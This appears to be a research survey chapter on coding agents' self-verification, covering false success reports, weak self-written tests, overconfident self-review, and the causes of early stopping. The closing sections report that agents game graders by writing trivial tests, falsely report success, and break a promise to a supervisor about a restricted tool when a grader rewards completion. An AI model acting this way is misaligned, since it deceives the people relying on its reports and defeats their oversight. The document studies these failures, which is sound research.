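Each of the benchmark's 51 tasks gives the agent a research paper, its code and a new cloud computer without the necessary software. The agent must install and repair whatever the paper's experiment needs. A hidden evaluator then runs a small version of a chosen experiment and checks its output. Five models attempted every task in the OpenHands harness, and 181 of the 255 runs failed. The agent itself ended 102 of the failed runs, and the others reached a time or step limit.

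| Model | Tasks solved | Failures the agent ended itself | Of these, reported as success | Of these, with a meaningful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Grok-4.20 | 6 | 28 | 11 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 4 | 42 | 17 | 33 |
| Total | 74 | 102 | 60 | 86 |

A meaningful check meant running a real script, program, training job or model from the paper's code. In the other 16 cases, the agent only did something shallower, such as importing a library or displaying a help message. Whenever the three models that solved the most tasks failed a task, they had run a meaningful check before stopping, and they reported success. Being more willing to test would not have helped these models, because they needed to choose better what to test.

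Of the 102 failed runs that the agent ended, 60 ended with a report of success, which made them premature acceptances, and 32 with a report of partial completion. The partial reports were usually accurate. In one task, for example, GPT-5.4-Mini correctly reported that it could not adapt an old key-value store called SILT to a modern programming library. Even if all 74 successful runs also reported success, at most 74 of 134 success reports (55%) were right, which is close to the 52% pass reliability that Luo and colleagues found for first checks.

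One failure by GPT-5.3-Codex shows how drift happens. The paper introduced AdaLoRA, a method that fine-tunes language models by adjusting relatively few parameters.

1. The agent reads the paper and inspects the code.
2. It creates a Python environment and installs PyTorch, a machine-learning library, along with the paper's own library, loralib.
3. It writes a smoke test, a quick check that something runs at all. The test builds a toy model from one of loralib's components.
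4. The test passes. The agent records "SUCCESS" in its report and stops.
5. The hidden evaluator starts the paper's own script, which fine-tunes a language model called DeBERTa on real data. The run uses 64 examples and three training steps, and should produce a file showing how AdaLoRA distributed its parameters.
6. The script aborts because a required package, `huggingface_hub`, is missing.

The smoke test correctly showed that loralib worked, but the experiment also needed software for loading the language model and the data, which the toy model never used. The agent could have run the paper's script for a few steps, which takes minutes, and seen the same error as the evaluator.

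The evaluator first checks for crashes, missing packages and compilation errors, then for the specific results the experiment should produce. 99 of the 181 failures showed up only in the second check, so checking for general errors alone would have missed more than half of the failures.

The instruction to "run a simple test" may have encouraged light checks. The agent also had to work out from the paper and code which experiment mattered. A prompt that named the experiment might reduce the drift, and a different harness might change how often agents stop. Neither change would solve the main difficulty for users who can't supply an exact target themselves.

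### The oracle problem

A test needs the right expected answer as well as the right target. Software testers call the source of that answer an oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem.

Some expected results are easy to determine. A web page should load without crashing, and a feature that nobody asked to change should give the same results as before. A new feature has no earlier version to compare with, so its expected results have to come from the request. An agent that writes both the code and the tests will usually base both on the same reading of that request.

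Suppose the agent had misread the date filter in the expense-tracking application. The developer wants an export from 1 March to 31 March to include both days, but the model treats the end date as a cut-off:

```python
def in_range(day, start, end):
    return start <= day < end      # leaves out the last day

def test_last_day():
    assert not in_range(MARCH_31, MARCH_1, MARCH_31)
```

A test that contains the same mistake as the code will pass. If someone later corrects the code, the test will fail, and an agent that trusts the test may put the mistake back. A test that uses the program's current output as the expected answer has the same weakness, because any repeatable output will pass.

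If a model misreads one requirement in ten and writes both the code and the tests from that reading, the tests catch none of these mistakes. If a second author wrote the tests and independently misread one requirement in ten, both authors would misread the same requirement only one time in a hundred. With two language models, the rate may be much higher. Iyengar's study of eight judges, described in the previous section, found many wrong answers that most of the models accepted.

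### Writing more tests, or fewer

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined whether agents that write more tests solve more tasks. They analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in the small harness mini-SWE-agent, whose prompt recommends testing edge cases but leaves the details to the model. Of these, 3,000 were ordinary runs in which six models from 2025 each attempted every task once.

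How often models wrote tests varied widely and did not match their success rates. GPT-5.2 created new test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The top model, Claude Opus 4.5, created them on 83.6% and solved 74.4%. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of tests, because the models also differ in how well they write code. But within each model, the share of runs with new test files was fairly similar for solved and unsolved tasks (97.5% and 97.8% for Kimi).

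Many of these test files did little automatic checking. An assertion such as `assert result == 5` fails if the result is wrong, whereas `print(result)` only displays the result and leaves the model to check whether it is right. All five models that wrote enough tests to analyse used more prints than assertions. On solved tasks with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 prints and 5 assertions. More than half of each model's assertions checked for an exact value, so they depended on the model supplying the right one.

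The other 2,000 runs repeated the tasks with changed prompts that instructed two models to write at least one new test file and two others to write none.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks on which the agent switched as asked | Tasks solved, before and after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −3.7% |
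| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved tasks was statistically significant. This result is useful to people who pay for these runs, because Kimi used about half as many input tokens when it stopped writing test files. It is also what one would expect if many of the tests relied on the same interpretation of the task as the code.

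The experiment does not show that testing is useless, because agents in every condition could still run the project's existing tests and try out code from the command line. The repositories in SWE-bench Verified come with human-written tests, and an agent building something new has fewer of these to rely on. The results also don't rule out real losses. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from −6.4 to +1.2 percentage points. With GPT-5.2, 27 tasks went from unsolved to solved and 27 from solved to unsolved, and a single run per condition can't separate the effect of the prompt from chance.

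In the 2023 Reflexion experiments, the agent solved clearly fewer hard Rust problems when it ran its retry loop without writing its own tests. The problems were isolated and had no existing test suite.

### Measuring what a test can catch

The number of tests is a poor measure of their strength. A common alternative is code coverage, the share of the program that runs during the tests. *SCATE* (2026) describes agents that favour simple functions and straightforward paths even when told to maximise coverage. In its example, an agent reported that its tests were "generated and verified" when they had run only 31% of the program's branches, the alternative paths that follow each decision in the code.

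High coverage doesn't guarantee that tests will catch faults, because a test can run a line without checking its result. Mutation testing measures fault detection more directly. A tool creates mutants, which are copies of a correct program with one deliberate fault in each. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Two tests might run the corrected date filter, `start <= day <= end`, with a range of 1 to 31 March. One checks that the filter includes 10 March, and the other checks that it excludes 10 April.

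| Mutant | Fault | 10 March test | 10 April test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `start <= day < end` | Leaves out the last day | Passes | Passes | Survives |
| `day <= end` | Ignores the start date | Passes | Passes | Survives |
| `start <= day` | Ignores the end date | Passes | Fails | Killed |
| `True` | Includes every date | Passes | Fails | Killed |

The tests run all of the code, so coverage is 100%, but the mutation score is 50%. Adding tests for 31 March and 10 February would kill the two surviving mutants. In practice, the gap can be much larger. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* reports that some test suites reached 100% coverage with a mutation score of only 4%.

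The SWE-Mutation benchmark (Findings of ACL 2026) applies the method to tests that models write for individual issues in 53 projects. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) extends it to whole applications. Agents received a detailed description of each of 165 command-line programs, typically more than 5,000 words, and had to write a complete test suite without seeing the code. The researchers made an average of 74 mutants of each program, each breaking a single requirement. They also had the same agents build the programs from the same descriptions.

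| Model | Mutants killed | Tests with a correct expected result | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

A test counted as having a correct expected result only if it passed on the original program. The strongest models rarely got expected results wrong, so a detailed description largely solved the oracle problem for them. Their tests still missed about half of the faults. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a working copy of the program, so that it could look up any expected answer, raised its share of correct tests to 98.4% but barely changed the share of mutants its tests killed (38.1%).

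The tests missed faults mainly because they left out cases. Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites contained, and its tests often skipped combinations of inputs. The code-search tool ast-grep should accept several files at once, but one mutant ignored the second file. Sol tested the command with a single file and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5 used two files and caught it. A grading scheme in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) ranks a check that covers "only happy path" (the case where nothing unusual happens) below one that covers the main paths.

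Other tests ran the right feature but accepted almost any result. The same tool can produce a command-completion script for the Elvish shell, but one mutant produced a script for Zsh, a different shell, instead. Claude Opus 5's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned the tool's commands, so the Zsh script passed. The JSON test in the expense-tracking example has the same weakness.

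More reasoning helped somewhat, raising Sol's score from 31.3% at its lowest reasoning setting to 46.5% at a very high one. Combining tests from different models helped less. In a comparison of three models, Claude Opus 5's test suite alone killed 54% of the mutants, and all three suites together killed 59%.

These mutants are harder to catch than many ordinary bugs. The researchers designed each one to break as little as possible, and 73% of them failed exactly one test in the reference suite. So a mutation score of 55% does not mean that an agent's tests miss 45% of the mistakes it makes in practice. Weak tests are also not unique to agents. *LoLBench* (2026) reports that the original tests for a set of large software tasks caught 61% of 1,688 solutions designed to break a requirement.

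In another respect, the conditions were easier than usual, because Egashira and colleagues had refined the descriptions until they contained enough detail to build and test the programs. When they replaced the refined descriptions with the developers' own documentation for 30 of the applications, the share of Sol's tests with a correct expected result fell from 86.7% to 75.4%, and the share of mutants the tests killed fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

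## How models judge code they have just written

After the checks run, the model has to interpret the results. In the expense-tracking example, it treated 124 passing tests as proof that it had finished, although it had met only three of the five requirements.

In the FeatureArc study by Wang and colleagues, agents extended their own code in stages and usually dismissed tests that failed at the end of a stage. In a group of 321 such cases, the agent had checked only 23 times (7.2%) whether the test also failed on the code from before its own changes. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, agents did not notice the earlier errors.

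Models sometimes misjudge their code because they start from false assumptions about it. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined the reasoning that agents wrote while producing incorrect patches. The agents most often misstated how existing code behaved or what their changes would do. They misread requirements less often, but these misreadings accounted for a third of the false claims that the researchers linked to specific defects. Correcting false claims fixed only 22 of 188 failed runs, probably because many defects came from edits that went beyond the written reasoning or departed from it. A model that rereads its reasoning and finds no errors may therefore still have written faulty code.

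### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers often ask the model for a probability that the code is correct, because a number reveals more than "done" or "not done". Suppose a model rates five patches, two of which are correct:

| Patch | Outcome | Estimate | Estimate minus 32 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 90% | 58% |
| B | Wrong | 80% | 48% |
| C | Correct | 70% | 38% |
| D | Wrong | 60% | 28% |
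| E | Wrong | 60% | 28% |
| Average | 40% correct | 72% | 40% |

A model is well calibrated if its estimates match actual frequencies. For example, about 80% of the patches it rates as 80% likely to be correct should be correct. The model in the table is overconfident by 32 points on average. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group the estimates into ranges, find the gap between the average estimate and the share of correct patches in each range, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of patches in each range.

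Discrimination is the ability to rank correct patches above wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the curve from the discussion of resampling, where each point corresponds to a different cut-off for accepting a patch. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains six pairs of one correct and one wrong patch. The correct patch has the higher estimate in five of them (the exception is C, which has a lower estimate than B), so the AUROC is 0.83.

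Subtracting 32 points from every estimate corrects the average but doesn't change the order of the estimates, so the AUROC stays the same. A model that gave every patch 40% would also have the right average, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its estimates would not help choose which patches to accept. The Brier score reflects both the average and the order. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) gives the standard formula, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Lower scores are better, and the original estimates score 0.29, the shifted estimates 0.19, and the constant 40% estimate 0.24.

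An AUROC pooled across many tasks can also overstate how well a model distinguishes its successful attempts from its failed ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) explains that the pooled figure can be high merely because the model is more confident on easy tasks. An agent deciding whether to stop needs to know whether its current attempt at a single task is right, so a cleaner measure compares successful and failed attempts at the same task.

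### Estimates before and after seeing the patch

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both properties for three coding models. Each model attempted 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions average 107 lines of changes across about four files. Fresh instances of the same model then estimated the chance of success. One instance saw only the task and the original project. Another saw the finished patch in place, and a third saw the patch with a prompt to look for bugs before giving its estimate. All of these instances could read and search files but couldn't run code.

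The table gives the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before the patch | After the patch | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

When reviewing their own patches, the models overestimated their success by 34 to 55 percentage points and ranked correct patches above wrong ones only slightly more often than chance. Across all methods, 62% of the success estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for solved tasks were below 30%. If a harness accepted every patch with an estimate of at least 70%, the ordinary review would have a miss rate of 72%.

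All three models discriminated slightly better before they saw the patch than after. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (for Claude, 0.49–0.78 before and 0.42–0.67 after), so the differences could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that seeing the finished patch helped, as one would expect it to. An estimate made beforehand can reflect only how hard the task looks, so apparent difficulty was at least as good a guide as the code.

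Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch anchors the model's judgement. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the attempt, the model estimated a 45% chance of success, because it would have to know the exact name of an option in Chromium, the software qutebrowser is built on. The instance that saw the patch judged the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

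A separate instance also estimated the chance of success from the record of a run when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37%, then to 17%, compared with 61% for finished patches. But estimates fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, so a harness could not have used the drop to decide which runs to abandon.

In ordinary self-verification, unlike in this experiment, an agent can run tests, which should help it judge its code. It also judges the code in the same conversation where it wrote it, which may not help. The raters here also saw the patch without the coding agent's closing message. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, observe that confident summaries often hide what a patch has left out.

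### Asking for bugs instead of correctness

Prompting the models to look for bugs brought every model's estimates closer to its true success rate. The share of failed tasks with an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. Each review took more steps (23.4, compared with 12.7) and cost more ($0.52, compared with $0.23).

In one case, OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, needed to return an additional identifier in its search results. The agent's patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches from its search index, but the patch was incomplete in a way that a quick review would miss.

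1. The ordinary reviewer saw a one-line change that matched the treatment of similar identifiers, and gave it an 85% chance of being correct.
2. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, to the function that assembles the response.
3. That function did not include the new field, so the program would fetch the identifier and then leave it out of the results.
4. This reviewer gave the patch 25%, and the patch did fail.

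A single case can't show whether the prompt helps the model tell good patches from bad ones. The prompt might just lower the model's estimates of success for every patch, which would improve calibration whenever most patches are wrong. To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues measured how much the prompt lowered the estimates for correct patches and for wrong ones.

| Model | Average drop, correct patches | Average drop, wrong patches | AUROC, ordinary and bug-seeking |
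|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55, 0.64 |

For GPT, the bug-seeking prompt in effect subtracted a fixed amount from every estimate, like the 32 points in the earlier example. Keeping the ordinary prompt and rescaling its estimates with a curve fitted to the known outcomes calibrated them much better, with an error of 0.01 against 0.30 for the bug-seeking prompt. But GPT's original estimates barely distinguished right from wrong code, so the rescaled ones probably all sit near 35%. Such estimates are well calibrated but can't help a validation stage decide which code to approve.

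For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on wrong patches than on correct ones, which suggests that the search turned up real evidence. Neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.18 and *p* = 0.09), and Gemini had only 22 successes in the sample. The prompt is easy to try, but a developer should check whether it changes which patches the model rejects, not just how many.

### The same patch inside and outside the conversation

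Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model judges a patch differently when the patch appears as its own earlier work. They gave models issues from SWE-bench along with the relevant files. The model wrote each patch in a single attempt, and the benchmark's tests determined whether it was correct. The model then rated its correctness on a ten-point scale in one of three layouts:

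- In a fresh conversation, with the patch in the user's message, the AUROC was 0.99.
- In the next turn of a conversation, with the patch as the model's own previous message, it was 0.92.
- In the same reply in which the model wrote the patch, it was 0.89.

The fresh reader ranked a wrong patch above a correct one in about 1 pair out of 100, while the model that had just finished writing did so in about 11 out of 100. Ratings of correct patches changed little between layouts, but wrong patches, which the review is supposed to stop, got higher ratings from the model that had just finished writing.

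When the patches came from another model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both layouts that presented them as the rater's own work. It fell only when the model had actually written the code, so the layout alone doesn't explain the loss. If developers test a self-review step on a fixed collection of patches, the step will therefore look more reliable than it is in use. In a related test of security ratings, telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect.

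This seems to conflict with another result from Kaddour and colleagues, who found that a preference for one's own work could not explain overconfidence. In a small comparison (*N* = 25), GPT's average confidence was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Some of the preference for GPT's patches was deserved, since GPT solved more tasks. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

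Both findings can hold because the experiments varied different things. Kaddour and colleagues varied who wrote the patch but always showed it to a fresh instance, while Khullar and colleagues kept the patch the same and varied where it appeared in the conversation. A fresh instance avoids the extra leniency models show toward code they have just written, but it is still too optimistic about code in general. An agent that judges its code in the same conversation it wrote it in is exposed to both problems, so Kaddour's figures may understate its overconfidence. Neither study tested this in a long session with dozens of tool calls.

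The two studies disagree far more about how well a fresh reader can judge. Khullar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99, which is close to perfect, while Kaddour reports 0.51 to 0.58, which is close to guessing. The tasks probably account for most of the gap. Khullar and colleagues supplied the relevant files and used one-shot patches, and many of the faults in those patches may have been obvious. Kaddour's patches came from agents that had worked on multi-file changes for up to about 15 minutes and had already removed the faults they could see. Kaddour's setup is closer to the end of a real run, so the 0.99 is weak evidence of how reliable a fresh review would be there.

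### The self-correction blind spot

Doubts about self-review predate coding agents. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of the time did not improve their reasoning by reviewing their answers without outside feedback. It recommended using such feedback where available, and cited the gains in code generation when a model sees the results of running its program. The mathematics results in the 2023 Self-Refine paper fit this pattern.

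A model that fails to correct an error may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes the two cases by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own partly written answer. If the user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, the model corrects the error. If the model's own answer already contains that statement, the model often ends its reply without correcting it, even though its response to the user shows that it has the knowledge to do so.

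The size of the blind spot is the share of the model's corrections that disappears when the error moves into its own answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when an error is in the user's message, but 28% of the time when the same error is in its own output, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the average was 64.5%. The errors ranged from simple arithmetic mistakes to flawed steps in long mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models that could be tested this way, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

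Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models already had much of the ability they seemed to lack. Tsui traced the problem to training data. The typical answer in the usual collections of examples contains no word that marks a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". The typical example in two large collections of text written by reasoning models contains between 30 and 170 of them. Current coding agents mostly use reasoning models, so the 64.5% blind spot rate is probably too high for them. However, longer reasoning did not consistently remove the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found.

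Tests with planted errors also overstate how much a model could gain from seeing its own work as someone else's. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. A planted error is usually one the model would not have made, whereas a natural error often reflects a gap in its knowledge, which remains when the text appears to be someone else's.

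A fresh conversation or a prompt to reconsider helps when the model would catch the mistake on a second look. But if the model misreads "from 1 March to 31 March" the same way each time, it will approve the faulty date filter from the previous section again.

### Judgement in newer models

More recent evidence is mixed. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then predicted their score on hidden tests, from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and their predictions bore little relation to their results. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, predicting scores in the mid-90s for several programs that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10 points.

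Opus 5's tendency to underestimate its scores does not show that it judges its work better. Its programs averaged 96.8% on the first turn, compared with 82.0% for Sol, and a model that habitually answers "about 85" will underestimate excellent work and overestimate poor work. On one hard task, rebuilding the PHP language, both models gave themselves around 70 but actually scored 7 and 14.5.

Models can also be overconfident before they start work. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the large open model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 15 points and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 41. On one task involving a server with login tokens, both models predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

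Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether models could pick a successful attempt from 32 at the same task, so recognising easy tasks gave no advantage. Qwen produced all the attempts, and each model scored them from the written record without running anything.

| Method of choosing | Successful choice, TBLite | Successful choice, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
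| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Perfect choice | 85.0% | 56.2% |

Even the small model, Qwen, did better than chance at judging its own work, but it could still fail badly. On a task where only one of its 32 attempts had succeeded, Qwen scored 31 of them as successes, while GLM-5.2 identified the successful one.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models, some of the newest, review 90 especially difficult patches for Django, a Python web framework. The models worked in a fresh context where they could run code. All 90 patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels identified 55 as wrong. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much it reasons and checks.

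| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low, medium and high effort | Correct patches rejected at low, medium and high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 6%, 9%, 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 6%, 20%, 11% |

More effort helped, but the best setting still accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Whenever a model skipped its reasoning, it accepted the patch, as Opus did in 18 of its 90 reviews at low effort. At high effort, an acceptance by Opus multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by about 2.1, so if half of the patches were wrong, 67.5% of those it accepted would be correct.

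The labels may make the reviewers look worse than they are. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so some of these acceptances could be reasonable. Without those patches, the sample is too small to confirm that more effort helps any of the models. Asking the same reviewer again may catch few of the remaining misses, because Opus never changed its verdict when it reviewed 20 patches a second time at high effort. With so few repeats, though, the true rate of change could be as high as 16%.

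Stated confidence is more useful in some other kinds of work. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found an average AUROC of 0.85 for the confidence that web-research agents gave with their final answer, though no signal it tested exceeded 0.60 halfway through a run. Some of that 0.85 may come from telling easy questions from hard ones. The best models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) had a calibration error of about 0.07, compared with 0.37 to 0.66 for Kaddour's models in ordinary patch reviews. The best *ConfidenceBench* models answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly, so habitually high estimates caused less error there. Researchers can also estimate confidence from a model's internal activity, which worked better than surface signals in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026).

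A model's confidence can also fall without good reason. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) found that when a user complained without naming a fault, Gemini models lowered their confidence equally on correct and incorrect work. In one set of patch reviews, Gemini 4.0 Argon abandoned correct work in 8.9% of cases after mistaken criticism, and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in 28.4%. Both figures fell to zero when the model wrote down its main claims, its evidence and its confidence in each one before reading the complaint. Writing the same list afterwards barely helped. With no user to object, listing the claims and rechecking the weakest before submission improved both the answers and the confidence estimates.

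## Why agents stop before the work is finished

In the expense-tracking example, the agent marked its JSON function as unfinished with a comment and then ended the run. Weak tests and generous judgement explain how the stub passed validation, but not why the agent stopped there instead of writing the missing lines. Researchers and developers have proposed four causes, which are hard to tell apart in the record of a single run because they all end in the same confident closing message. However, each cause implies a different change that should keep the agent working longer.

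| Possible cause | Change that should delay stopping | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded whatever a grader checked | Convincing the model that the grader checks more | Experiments on related behaviour |
| Missed requirements produce no error message | Making them produce one | Observation |
| The context window is filling up | Giving the model more room, or the appearance of it | Observation, including a comparison of two models |
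| The agent lacks the ability or budget to continue | A stronger model or a larger budget | An experiment that kept agents working, with mixed results |

Several of these can operate in the same run.

### Rewards for passing a check

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a task requires a JSON file and the grader never opens it, an attempt with a stub gets the same score as a complete one.

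In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu reports that large coding agents, during training and evaluation, reasoned about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy ones and stopped as soon as these passed. Fu suggests that the model does just enough to satisfy the grader it imagines. This is a practitioner's hypothesis, without counts or a controlled comparison, and Fu says the underlying cause is still unclear.

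The hypothesis builds on *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward hacking, by contrast, is a strategy for raising the score, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped. A model can reward hack out of habit, without reasoning about the grader, and a reward-seeking model can leave every test intact. In the expense application, deleting a failing JSON test would be reward hacking. If the model instead wrote a stub because it expected the grader to check only that the server replies, that would be reward-seeking, and a monitor that looks for altered tests would miss it.

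Training can also produce trivial tests in a model that has no beliefs about a grader. *MONA* (2025), from Google DeepMind, studied an agent that first writes tests and then a program to pass them. Fu illustrates what the agent learned with a test and a program like these:

```python
assertEqual(f([]), [])     # the test

def f(items):              # the program
    return []
```

If *f* is meant to sort a list, a test that checks only that an empty list stays empty is correct, but a program can pass it and still be wrong for almost every other input. According to Fu, the agent's programs did very badly on held-out tests. If the reward depends on passing the agent's own tests, training reinforces weak tests because they make the next step easier. *MONA* calls this multi-step reward hacking, although the agent doesn't tamper with anything. The incentive depends on the agent setting its own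 standard, because a weak self-written test earns nothing by itself when hidden tests decide the reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking model and one that simply does what the user wants behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs so that the two conflicted. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes the procedure, which for one coding habit works like this:

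1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In some, graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. In others, users prefer for-loops, a longer way to get the same result.
2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Both copies get the same programming tasks, which mention neither preference.
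4. The researchers compare how often each copy uses comprehensions.

If the first copy used them in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The opposing preference is needed because a model that learns only what graders like may infer that users like it too. In early trials without the opposing preference, the method failed to identify whom a model was trying to please, even when the researchers had trained it to please a particular party.

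Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three style choices, tended to grow during training. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

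In a second experiment with more at stake, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't complete its coding task without it. One set of documents stated that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader rewards completion | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
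|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader can change what a model does, since the two copies differed only in the documents they had learned from. The method also passed a check on models with known habits. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

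The experiments measured coding style and honesty, but not when an agent stops. One could adapt the method by teaching one copy that the grader runs only a few basic tests and another that the grader checks every requirement. If the first copy stopped earlier on the same tasks, the result would directly support Fu's explanation.

The effect may also depend on the training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, but did not find it. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

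Fu also reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 calls stopping early and cutting corners "agentic laziness", but the term doesn't explain why it happens. Højmark and colleagues summarise two other system cards that come closer to identifying a cause. In one, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which the model wrote nothing about grading. In the other, researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Neither result shows that grader awareness causes early stopping in particular.

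One of Fu's own figures fits the hypothesis less well. During an OpenAI training run, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, which are more like ordinary coding tasks, the share stayed at zero. This doesn't rule out Fu's explanation, because models can act on a suspicion without writing it down.

### How training can spread a habit nobody rewarded

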